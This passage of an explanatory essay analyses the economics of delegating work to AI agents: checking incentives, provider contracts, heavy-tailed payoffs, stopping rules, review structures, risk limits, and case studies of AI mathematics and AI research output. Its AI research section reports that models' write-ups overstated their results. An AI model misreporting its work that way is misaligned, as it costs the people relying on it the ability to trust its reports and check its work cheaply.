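Under the default parameters, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, and it bears 0.3 of the worker's cost. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Running the system is free, and checking with effort s costs s.

For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, doing the task by hand costs 2.5. The worker then gets 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2, and the institution gets 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75.

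If the worker delegates without checking, their payoff is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, a gain of 1.1. The institution's payoff is 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9, a drop of 1.85. The worker saves 2.5 units of effort, but that saving is worth only 0.75 to the institution, and the extra failures reduce its payoff by 2.6.

Whether this worker checks depends on what catching errors is worth to them. Redoing a failed task is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, because success instead of failure is a difference of 14, the worker succeeds 75% of the time, and the work costs 2.5. The AI system fails 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. The worker adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

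s = √(2.8/2α) − 1/(2α).

This is positive only if ability, α, is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. A worker below that level doesn't check at all. At an ability of 1, the best effort is 0.68, which catches 58% of errors and raises the success rate to 80%.

| Checking ability | Effort | Errors caught | Success rate | Worker, against no AI | Institution, against no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
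| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | +1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | +1.55 | +0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | +2.03 | +1.73 |

The worker gains in every row. The institution gains only once the worker's ability reaches about 0.37, so between 0.18 and 0.37 the worker checks but the institution loses. At 0.37 the success rate is 73%, slightly below the worker's own 75%, but the savings in effort make up the difference.

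Huang and colleagues chose these parameters to make the switches visible, so the sizes of the gains and losses aren't estimates for any real workplace. They also fit the model to data from a clinician reading X-rays, which they describe as an illustration rather than a test. The clinician was right in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI, while the AI system alone was right in 14 (36.8%). The resulting estimate that the clinician caught 9.3% of the system's errors depends on a difference of one case.

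### Why the institution wants more checking

In this example, an extra percentage point of detection is worth 0.028 to the worker and 0.066 to the institution. A unit of checking effort costs the worker 1 and the institution 0.3. The institution would therefore like the worker to check as hard as possible. Going from an effort of 0.68 to full effort would cost the worker with an ability of 1 only 0.07 and bring the institution another 0.49. Both could be better off if the institution paid the worker for the extra effort.

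If a worker's checking ability is below about 0.24, delegating the task leaves the institution worse off than having the worker do it by hand, even if the worker checks with full effort. Telling this worker not to delegate would therefore avoid a loss that more careful checking could only reduce.

Huang and colleagues consider paying workers to check. If the institution pays 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker in the example starts checking at an ability of 0.14 instead of 0.18. At an ability of 1, the institution's gain, net of the payment, rises from 1.73 to 1.82. A bonus of 1 unit for every success works worse here. The institution's gain falls to 1.03 because it pays the bonus on all the tasks that would have succeeded anyway, and the success rate rises by only half a point. The bonus can do better if it is large enough to move a worker from unchecked delegation back to manual work.

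The institution can pay for effort only if it can observe it. An employer can see that someone had a file open for an hour or ticked every box on a form, but neither proves that they looked for errors. If pay depends on such signs, some workers will produce them without doing the checking.

Making the worker liable for failures avoids this problem because liability depends only on the result. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. If a larger penalty raised the worker's stake to 26, the worker with an ability of 0.1 would go back to working by hand, and the institution would avoid the loss of 1.85. But even someone who works carefully by hand fails 25% of the time, so the larger penalty would reduce their payoff from 2 to −1. The institution would have to raise their fixed pay to keep them. Large penalties also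 have limited effect on an employee who can't pay them.

### Contracts with the company that runs the agent

A similar conflict exists between a customer and an AI provider. The customer usually can't see which model produced an output, and as Saig and colleagues explain, the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Paying for results reduces this temptation, but someone then has to measure them.

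In one example, checking the output costs as much as the provider and customer could gain from their deal. The provider can use a free model that produces nothing of value or a better model that costs 1 and produces an output worth 2. If the two sides could trust each other, they would have a gain of 1 to share. But the customer can tell which model the provider used only by inspecting the output, which costs 1. To get the better model, the customer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which uses up the full value of the output.

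Random inspection can reduce the cost of checking if the customer pays more for outputs that pass than for those it doesn't inspect. The customer could inspect one output in ten, pay 10 for each one that passes, and pay nothing for the rest. The provider would still receive 1 on average, and inspection would cost only 0.1 per output, leaving the customer with 0.9. Inspecting one in 100 and paying 100 would leave it with 0.99. Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, since the customer could push the cost of inspection towards zero by promising ever larger payments ever more rarely. They consider a contract in which the customer can't pay more for an output that passes inspection than for one it doesn't inspect. In their example, this removes the benefit of random inspection. If the customer inspects a share q of outputs, it must pay at least 1/q for each pass to make the better model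 worthwhile for the provider, so it must also pay at least 1/q for each uninspected output. This leaves the customer with 2 − 1/q − q, which is never more than zero.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that pays the provider a fixed share of the output's value. They argue that the usual method, charging per token (a small piece of text the model processes), rewards providers for long answers and unnecessary computation. Under the value-sharing contract, the provider chooses the model and how much computation to buy, and each additional unit of computation improves the output less than the one before.

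Each model has a minimum share, τ, below which the provider won't do any work with it. If only one model is available, the customer's best offer is √τ. For example, if τ is 4%, the customer should offer 20%. The provider then produces 80% of the highest quality the model can reach, and the customer keeps 64% of the maximum value. Offering 50% would raise quality to 92% but leave the customer with only 46%. If a better, more expensive model is also available, the provider may use the cheaper one until the provider's share reaches a certain level, then switch abruptly. The customer has to decide whether the better model is worth raising the share that far.

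Sreenivas and Larson calibrated this on mathematics and general knowledge questions and found that simple learning programs playing the two sides settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. Measuring quality costs almost nothing for these questions because their answers are known, but for a report or a code change it costs as much as a good check. If that cost is the same for every output, it doesn't affect the best share to offer, but it may make the contract not worth signing.

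Liability could give the provider a stronger reason to prevent errors. Saig and colleagues assume, as is standard in contract theory, that a provider can lose its fee but never has to pay compensation. Suppose the firm pays $20 per output and withholds it when the output is wrong. With a 60% error rate, the provider loses an average of $12 per output and would spend no more than that on catching errors, while the firm would lose $1,200 per output by using the wrong ones. A provider that had to cover the firm's loss would have reason to spend far more on checking before delivery, though it would also charge much more than $20.

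### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues study one worker doing one task, and they assume that the worker's ability to check doesn't improve with practice or decline from lack of use. In the basic model, the worker also knows how often the AI system is right. When they drop that last assumption, workers who overestimate the system's accuracy delegate too much, and the institution loses more often. When tasks differ in difficulty, the boundaries between gains and losses blur but don't disappear.

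The model also leaves out false rejections. Huang and colleagues removed from the X-ray data the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician had overridden a correct AI result.

The model assigns every success the same value, which is its most serious omission for agents with rare large wins. One extension allows quality to vary between 0 and 1, but the best output still can't be worth more than a full success, and the worker gains nothing from noticing an exceptional one. In the running example, a check that catches 80% of errors and rejects two of the 40 good outputs has a false rejection rate of 5%. The firm still makes $68,200 if both rejected outputs are ordinary successes, but it loses $31,400 if they are the two large wins.

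## What changes when a few outputs carry most of the value or most of the harm?

In the running example, two outputs out of 100 decide whether the firm makes a profit. Statisticians often describe such lopsided values with a Pareto distribution. The chance that an output is worth more than x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail index. A lower tail index means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the average value is am/(a − 1). If a is 1 or lower, the average is infinite, so in practice a sample's average never settles, because a larger output eventually raises it.

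### How much the best outputs carry

The top fraction q of outputs consists of everything worth more than m/q^(1/a). The average output above any threshold is worth a/(a − 1) times that threshold, and multiplying this by q and dividing by the overall average gives the top fraction's share of the total value:

q^(1 − 1/a).

With a tail index of a = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the top 1% of outputs hold 22% of the value. Value is even more concentrated in the running example, where two of the 40 good outputs hold 93% of it, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.02.

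The value of the best of n outputs grows roughly as n^(1/a), while the cost of checking them grows in proportion to n. With a = 1.5, checking eight times as many outputs costs eight times as much, but the best one is only about four times as valuable.

| Tail index | Share held by top 1% | Share held by top 20% | Growth in the best output when n rises eightfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.15 | 55% | 81% | 6.1x |
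| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 4x |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 2.8x |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 2x |

This slowdown matters only if the firm can use just one output, as when it needs a design for a particular part. A firm that merges code changes can keep all the good ones, so their total value grows in proportion to n.

Suppose a firm orders several designs for a part and uses only the best one. The designs' values follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and a minimum of $500, and checking each design costs $150. The best of n designs is worth about 2.68 × $500 × n^(2/3) on average. After paying for the checks, the firm makes about $13,900 on average from 100 designs and $15,800 from 211, the most profitable number, but loses about $16,000 with 1,000. At the most profitable number, checking costs two thirds of the best design's expected value. In general this share is 1/a, so a firm should be willing to spend a larger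 share on checking when the tail is heavier (smaller a).

### How long it takes to learn the average

All of this assumes that the firm knows the distribution, which it can learn only slowly from experience. If 2% of outputs are large wins, a batch of 50 contains none with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A firm that gives up on an agent after 50 outputs without a large win would drop a profitable one more than a third of the time. To get that risk below 5%, it would have to check 149 outputs, at a cost of $22,350.

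Measuring the average takes much longer than seeing one win. The good outputs add an average of $1,076 across all outputs, but the standard deviation is nearly $7,000. The firm would have to check about 4,200 outputs, at a cost of $630,000, to bring the standard error of its estimate down to 10% of the average.

The example has a largest possible win, but some distributions do not. For those, Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, compares how quickly averages settle with more data. When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the typical error in the sum of n values eventually grows as n^(1/a), the same rate as the largest value, because a few extreme values cause most of the error. The error in the average therefore shrinks as n^(1/a − 1). Halving it takes four times as much data for a normal distribution, eight times when a = 1.5, and about 280 times when a = 1.14, roughly the tail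 index behind the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of results.

### When to keep searching

A firm looking for one good output can decide after each check whether to continue. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when to stop. He imagines closed boxes, each with a fee for opening it and an unknown reward drawn from a known probability distribution. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and, after stopping, keeps only the best reward found or a fallback available from the start.

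Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, the fallback at which the searcher would be indifferent between opening that box and stopping. If there is no delay, z is the number for which

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c,

where x is the reward and c the fee. The left-hand side is the average amount by which the box beats the fallback. The searcher should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

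For a box that holds a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the formula simplifies to z = R − c/p. If the firm could use only one output, its large wins would give z = $50,000 − $150/0.02 = $42,500. It should keep checking unless it already has something worth more than that. If it has exactly $42,500, another check has a 2% chance of adding $7,500, so the expected gain of $150 equals the cost of the check. The 38 ordinary successes don't affect z, because a $200 output is no use to a firm that already has $42,500.

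Since only the upper end of the distribution counts, the rule often favours long shots. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop one process that costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances, or another that costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Developed alone, the safe process is worth 55.5 and the long shot 19.7. But the reservation price is about 56 for the safe process and 58 for the long shot, so the department should try the long shot first. If it fails, the department can still develop the safe process. Most people would probably get the order wrong, though the difference is small: the whole programme is worth 56.3 if the long shot goes first and 55.9 if the safe process does.

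The rule also beats ordering a fixed number. In the design example, the reservation price is about $22,200, and a firm that stops at the first design worth more than that makes $22,200 on average, compared with $15,800 from ordering a fixed number. It checks more designs on average, about 296, but stops sooner when it finds a good enough design early.

In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) apply the idea to language models by treating each generated answer as a box. The usual method generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. Their algorithm starts without the distribution of scores, so it keeps an optimistic estimate of the reservation price, updates it after each answer and stops when the best score exceeds it. It matched the scores of the usual method with 15–35% fewer answers.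 They work out in detail the case of an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With a heavy tail, the answers seen so far are much less useful for predicting the best one still to come.

Weitzman acknowledges that his model leaves out learning about related boxes, which may be its most serious omission for agents. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent can never produce a large win on this kind of task, and that otherwise 4% of its outputs are large wins. The average is still 2%, but each failure is now evidence that the agent can't produce a large win. A firm with no fallback should therefore give up after 62 checks without one, whereas the simple rule would have it continue forever.

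Weitzman's searcher also has to open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that both the order of inspection and the stopping point can change. Dropping it is like letting the firm use an output without checking it. In the running example, an unchecked output loses $124 on average, so this option is worthless, but it would matter for outputs whose errors cost little.

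### Many cheap tests or a few precise ones

A firm that can use every good output has to decide how to spread a limited checking budget over them. Internet companies face a form of this problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) asked in *A/B Testing* whether a company should test a few ideas on many users each or many ideas on few users each.

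Azevedo and colleagues analyzed 1,466 experiments on Bing, with an average of 19 million users. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most ideas hardly changed it, and the middle half of the measured effects lay within a band 0.036% wide. The largest effect was an improvement of 1.5%. People in the business value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. After allowing for random noise in the tests, the researchers estimated a tail index of 1.15. The average idea was slightly harmful, so launching everything untested would have made Bing worse.

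Whether to prefer small tests depends on whether the tail index is below 3. A test on n users has a random error proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the company launches only ideas whose results are several times larger than this error. It then catches the ideas whose true effect exceeds some multiple of 1/√n, and adding up their value gives an amount proportional to

n^((a − 1)/2).

If a is below 3, the exponent is below 1 and each additional user in a test adds less than the one before, so the company should spread its users over many ideas. If a is above 3, a small test finds almost nothing, so the company should pick a few ideas and run a larger test on each.

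At a = 1.15, the exponent is 0.075, so a test 20 times as large finds only about 25% more value. Similarly, in the full model, a test on one million users captures 75% of the value of a test on 20 million. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%. A marketing newsletter, *The inequality of A/B testing*, quotes two figures from a later version of the paper: 17% for this increase, and about 75% for the share of past gains that came from the top 2% of ideas. The final version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), makes the same recommendation.

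Small tests need a stricter standard for launching an idea, because a modest result is more likely to be luck. A firm could likewise check an agent's outputs more quickly and apply a stricter standard for accepting them. Suppose it spends its $15,000 on a $50 check of 300 outputs instead of a $150 check of 100, and accepts 60% of the large wins, none of the ordinary successes and 1% of the wrong outputs. It then gets $180,000 from the large wins, loses $3,600 on errors and makes $161,400 after paying for the checks. The 80% check of 100 outputs makes $68,600.

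The weak point is the assumption that a quick look can recognise a large win. An agent's wrong output can look exactly like one. A flawed proof of a famous conjecture appears just as valuable as a correct proof until somebody finds the mistake. In an A/B test, by contrast, random noise rarely produces an enormous result, so an enormous result is usually real. Even so, a few faulty experiments can look like spectacular successes, and Azevedo and colleagues discarded experiments that showed signs of technical trouble. In the firm's case, the quick look does better than the careful check as long as it passes less than about 27% of the wrong outputs.

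Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing result to other settings without measuring the tail there. Even at Bing, two measures of long-term use had tail indices of about 4, which favours large tests. However, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) raises two further problems: a company's extra ideas may be worse than its current ones, and researchers have hardly studied what false positives cost. Both seem likely to matter for agents, since producing more outputs is easy but finding more worthwhile tasks may not be.

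### The price of rejecting a large win

Bing nearly missed a large win. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes an employee who in 2012 suggested a new way to display ad headlines. The change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but it was one of hundreds of suggestions and managers gave it a low priority. When somebody eventually tested it, it raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year.

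In the running example, the firm makes a profit of $68,600 with the 80% check. If the check rejects one of the two large wins, the profit falls to $18,600. Without either win, the firm loses $31,400, whether the check rejected them or the agent never produced them.

Over 100 outputs, each additional percentage point of errors caught is worth $1,200, and each additional percentage point of good outputs rejected costs $1,076. So a stricter check that catches ten more points of errors isn't worthwhile if it also rejects 12 more points of good outputs. For the agent with 40 ordinary successes and no large wins, rejecting another point of good outputs costs only $80, so the firm could reject up to 15 more points of them to catch one more point of errors. A check should therefore be more lenient when a few outputs carry most of the value, unless it can tell which outputs might be large wins.

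### One approval or two

An organisation can adjust the balance between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones without training better reviewers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compare hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several people can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) add the cost of evaluation and ask how many people should evaluate a project.

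Suppose each of the firm's reviewers passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. If an output needs two approvals, the second reviewer checks only what the first passed, and 81% of good outputs and 4% of wrong ones get through. If one approval is enough, the second reviewer checks only what the first rejected, and 99% of good outputs and 36% of wrong ones get through. The totals below are for 100 outputs.

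| Rule | Large wins worth $50,000 | Large wins worth $100,000 | Large wins worth $200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | $57,840 | $147,840 | $327,840 |
| Both must approve | $60,156 | $141,156 | $303,156 |
| Either can approve | $40,524 | $139,524 | $337,524 |

Requiring both approvals is best when a large win is worth less than about $63,000. Between that and $146,000, a single reviewer is best, and above $146,000 it is best to give rejected outputs a second review. The reviewers are equally good in all three cases. If they make the same mistakes, a second opinion adds cost without changing any decision. When both must approve, shared mistakes would reduce the first figure in that row from $60,156 to $50,640. Two people who learned the same review checklist may be closer to making the same mistakes than to making independent ones.

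### Rare errors that outweigh every win

So far, we have assumed that every missed error costs $2,000. With the 80% check, the firm makes an average of $686 per output. Suppose that one output in 10,000 contains a far worse error that gets past the check. If that error costs $6.86 million, the firm breaks even on average. If it costs $20 million, the firm loses an average of $1,314 per output, even with the large wins included.

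The firm probably wouldn't learn this from experience. After 1,000 outputs, there is still a 90% chance that the error hasn't happened, and the agent's record would show a healthy profit. A short record usually makes an agent look worse than it is when gains are heavy-tailed, and better than it is when losses are.

War deaths are an extreme case. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) fits a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 0.53 to wars with more than 10,000 victims. A distribution with that index has no finite average, so the calculation has to assume an upper limit on deaths. The estimated average is about 3.5 times the average of the recorded wars, and 96% of those wars fall below the estimate. The 3.5 figure is rough, but the recorded average is probably far too low.

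Weitzman's model can include an accident that ends the search and destroys everything found so far. If each check in the running example carried a 1% chance of such an accident, the reservation price would fall from $42,500 to about $28,200. Weitzman also considers a machine that digs gold from several mines and may break down permanently after each one. It is best to start with the mine that has the highest ratio G/q, where G is the amount of gold and q is the chance of a breakdown.

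The same ratio helps in judging an agent whose errors could bankrupt the firm. A task that earns G and has a chance q of ending the business each time it runs will earn G/q on average before that happens. At $686 per output and a risk of one in 10,000, this comes to $6.86 million. A firm whose other business is worth $10 million shouldn't risk it for that amount, even though the firm would almost certainly make money for the first year or two.

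### When losses compound

Ruin is the extreme case of a broader problem with averages. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, considered a gambler who reinvests what is left after each bet. Gains and losses multiply instead of adding up, so a large loss shrinks every later gain. Kelly's gambler maximises the average logarithm of their capital, which is the same as maximising its long-run growth rate.

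Suppose a small company can repeatedly stake part of its capital on projects that agents carry out. Each project has a 3% chance of returning the stake plus a profit of 50 times the stake, and otherwise the company loses the stake. The average profit is 53 cents per dollar staked, so a company that maximised expected value would stake everything and have a 97% chance of going broke on the first project.

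Staking 10% of capital each time still gives an average gain of 5.3% per project, so after 100 projects companies would have, on average, 175 times their original capital. But the typical company wins three times in 100, which leaves it with 6³ × 0.9⁹⁷, or less than 1% of what it started with. A tiny number of very lucky companies account for the high average.

For a bet like this, Kelly's formula gives the best stake as p − (1 − p)/b, where p is the chance of winning and b the profit per dollar staked. Here it is 0.03 − 0.97/50, or about 1.1% of capital. If the company stakes more than about 2.5% of its capital on each project, it shrinks in the long run even though every project has a positive expected value. Rarer wins require smaller stakes, because the company must survive longer runs of losses.

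How much this matters to the firm in the running example depends on its reserves. A batch of 100 outputs contains no large win 13% of the time, and the firm then loses roughly $31,400. With $1 million in the bank, the firm can treat that loss as an ordinary bad month, but with $30,000 it has a 13% chance of going broke on the first batch, even though the batch's expected profit is $68,600.

### Limiting the worst case

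A firm can often reduce the size of the worst loss instead of giving up the agent. For example, a $20 million error that gets through once in 10,000 outputs costs an average of $2,000 per output.

Capping what a single output can do can lower the average cost of errors. If the error would be a mistaken payment and the agent can't pay out more than $10,000, the average cost falls from $2,000 to $1. The cap may also block some large wins, but in many jobs the harmful actions are different from the valuable ones. For example, an agent that writes code rarely needs permission to delete customers' records.

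Reversibility reduces the damage after an error occurs. If the firm can undo nine out of ten of these errors for $50,000 each, the average cost drops to about $205 per output, and the firm is back to making $481. An error shouldn't count towards the nine if undoing it depends on a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

With a staged release, the firm first gives a change to a small share of its users. Suppose it starts with 1%, and this stage reveals the fault 80% of the time, which limits the damage to $200,000. The average cost falls to $416 per output, and the firm makes $270 per output. If the delay also reduces the value of good outputs by 5%, the firm makes $54 less. Staged release does little against harm that appears only after a year, or against a leak of private data, which may be complete before anyone notices.

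### Expected value or caution

The case for maximising expected value is strongest when a firm makes many independent decisions and none of them can hurt it badly. Over 1,000 outputs, the firm needs about seven large wins to come out ahead and expects 20. The chance of six or fewer is less than one in 3,000. A manager who turned down each batch because it might lose $31,400 would give up a nearly certain profit. When each possible gain or loss is a small part of total capital, maximising the growth rate, as Kelly's rule does, leads to almost the same choices as maximising expected value.

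But an agent's errors may not be independent. Thousands of outputs can come from the same model, so one faulty update can cause the same error in all of them at once. If the check missed every error in a batch, the firm would lose $27,400 even with both large wins. The firm also doesn't know the probability of the worst errors, because it has seen few or none. It therefore seems better to limit the largest possible loss first, then maximise expected value among the remaining options. This excludes some options that would have turned out well, which is easier to justify when the aim is to avoid bankruptcy than when it is to avoid a bad month.

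A firm's own caution may still be too weak to protect other people. Suppose the firm is worth $5 million and its agent causes the $20 million error. The firm can lose only what it has, so the risk costs it an average of $500 per output, and it still expects to make $186. Customers and creditors bear the other $15 million, and including their losses turns that gain into an average loss of $1,314 per output.

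## Do agents produce large wins, and what do their errors cost?

The agent in the running example is invented, and real agents may produce large wins much more or much less often than twice in 100 outputs. To estimate the real rate, we need records that count failed attempts as well as successes. Mathematics has several such records, partly because open problems come in lists that someone can work through from beginning to end.

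### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

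Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, sort the 372 by how much the model achieved and how much the problem mattered.

| Kind of result | Number | Share of 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result on one of the "top 500" open problems | 90 | 2.3% |
| "Fields Medal level" | at least 3 | 0.08% |

AI models drew up the top 500 list, so it is only a rough guide to what mathematicians care about. One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros whose position was in doubt all lie in a vertical strip, and mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a sliver at its edges. The model's 199-page paper rules them out in a quarter of the strip.

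The 2% rate of large wins in the running example is therefore close to the rate for top 500 problems and about 27 times the rate for the very best results. The second comparison is uncertain, because three successes in 4,000 attempts are consistent with any true rate from about one in 6,500 to one in 460. If the true rate is three in 4,000, someone who tried 1,000 similar problems would have a 47% chance of getting no result that good.

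OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a result, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The zeta function paper did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost millions of dollars in computing, according to TechSpot, which is more than the problem's $1 million prize.

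OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors can only be higher, since four days is very little time to read 722 papers.

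The withdrawals also show that errors aren't always independent. A paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two new results from the same release, and four papers cite the zeta function result. An error in such a collection does more damage when more papers rely on the faulty one, so a reader with limited time should probably start with the papers the others cite most.

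About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had any. It also finds that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper.

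For the other 55%, or about 400 manuscripts, people have to judge the proofs by reading them. If each took one mathematician a week, the reading would take about eight working years and, at $2,500 a week, cost $1 million. The week is a guess, and a 199-page paper would surely take longer. But $1 million is within the range of the estimate for computing, so the price of an attempt can leave out half the cost if it counts only computing.

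### From 700 answers to five

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, follows a mathematics agent's answers through every stage of sorting. In December 2025, the researchers spent a week running the agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, which keeps track of the problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Aletheia checks its own proofs, and it marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then reviewed those answers.

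| Stage | Number left | Share of 700 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Passed the agent's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solution | 5 | 0.7% |
| Worth a research paper by itself | 0 | 0% |

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, and 137 of the remaining 200 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 had valid proofs of the wrong statement, so a reviewer who checked only whether the proof was valid would have accepted them. Sometimes the website or Erdős had misstated the problem. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia, which had not been given the site's conventions, used the wrong one.

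Eight of the last 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution for five of them and had apparently rediscovered one for the other three. So 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for new proofs, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists the five apparently new solutions separately from the eight earlier ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports four autonomous solutions from the study, one fewer than Feng and colleagues report.

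The figures also show that Aletheia's own check caught at most 78% of the wrong answers. It rejected 488 answers and missed 137 wrong ones, so even if every rejected answer was wrong, it caught 488 out of 625. Its false rejection rate is unknown because the team did not have the resources to grade the rejected answers. These could include a correct proof of something important, although the quality of the accepted answers makes this unlikely.

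Sorting took two rounds. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, first cut the answers to 27 as quickly as they could, accepting some mistakes. Specialists then examined those 27 closely and consulted outside experts. Of the paper's 24 authors, 18 are credited with mathematical contributions. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was establishing whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. The number of new solutions fell from nine to five during this step.

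If each of the 212 answers had cost the firm's $150 to check, the total would have been $31,800, or about $6,400 for each of the five new solutions. Days of searching old journals would cost far more than $150. The experts judged some of the five to be at the level of exercises for graduate students, so the project almost certainly cost more than its theorems were worth. However, Aletheia's answer to problem 1051 also became the starting point for a research paper, which human mathematicians wrote with help from AI.

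*Bolzano* (2026) describes a larger search of the same kind, with 3,800 automated attempts at open questions from research papers. There too, people had to review the output before any of it could count as a result.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

In *OEIS Open* (2026), researchers had Gemini pick 500 of 2,649 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, choosing ones that seemed interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. Their system settled 44 of these, and a person reviewed all 44.

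That is 8.8%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI and 9.0% for technically correct answers in the Erdős study. The similarity is almost certainly a coincidence, because the three rates count different things. OpenAI's figure includes partial results on well-known problems. Most of the correct answers in the Erdős study addressed the wrong question. The 44 conjectures were settled as stated, but most conjectures of this kind have probably received little attention. For 47% of those in the benchmark, the encyclopedia's entry lists no links or references.

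The rates also depend on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, five times the rate in October. A firm can likewise raise an agent's success rate by giving it only tasks that look easy, but it may then miss some of the large wins.

Even so, the top results have clearly improved. In December 2025, Aletheia produced nothing that merited its own paper. Ten months later, OpenAI's model produced several results that leading mathematicians would have been proud of, on problems that were harder on average. The share of problems with a valid answer doesn't reflect this improvement, since it was about 9% both times.

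### When agents do AI research

Agents have so far done worse at research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI models. The goal was to match a method that human researchers had recently devised and that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

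Developers train a model with one method, so once the human method exists, an agent's method with 15% of the gain is worth close to nothing unless the two can be combined. If nobody had anything better, the agent's method would have 15% of the value.

The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which makes checking more expensive. A reader who trusts the write-up can judge the work in an hour, but one who doesn't has to examine the data or repeat the experiments, and repeating them could cost as much as the original run. Overstatement is probably worse for the buyer than an honest report of failure, which takes almost no effort to act on.

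Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, because an agent that succeeded three quarters of the time would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The study is more useful for showing where the failures occurred. If the code was sound, a rejected attempt might still have saved time by letting a researcher keep the code and redo only the analysis.

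### Errors with known consequences

A bad proof or a failed experiment usually wastes time at worst, but an agent that can change a live system can do other damage.

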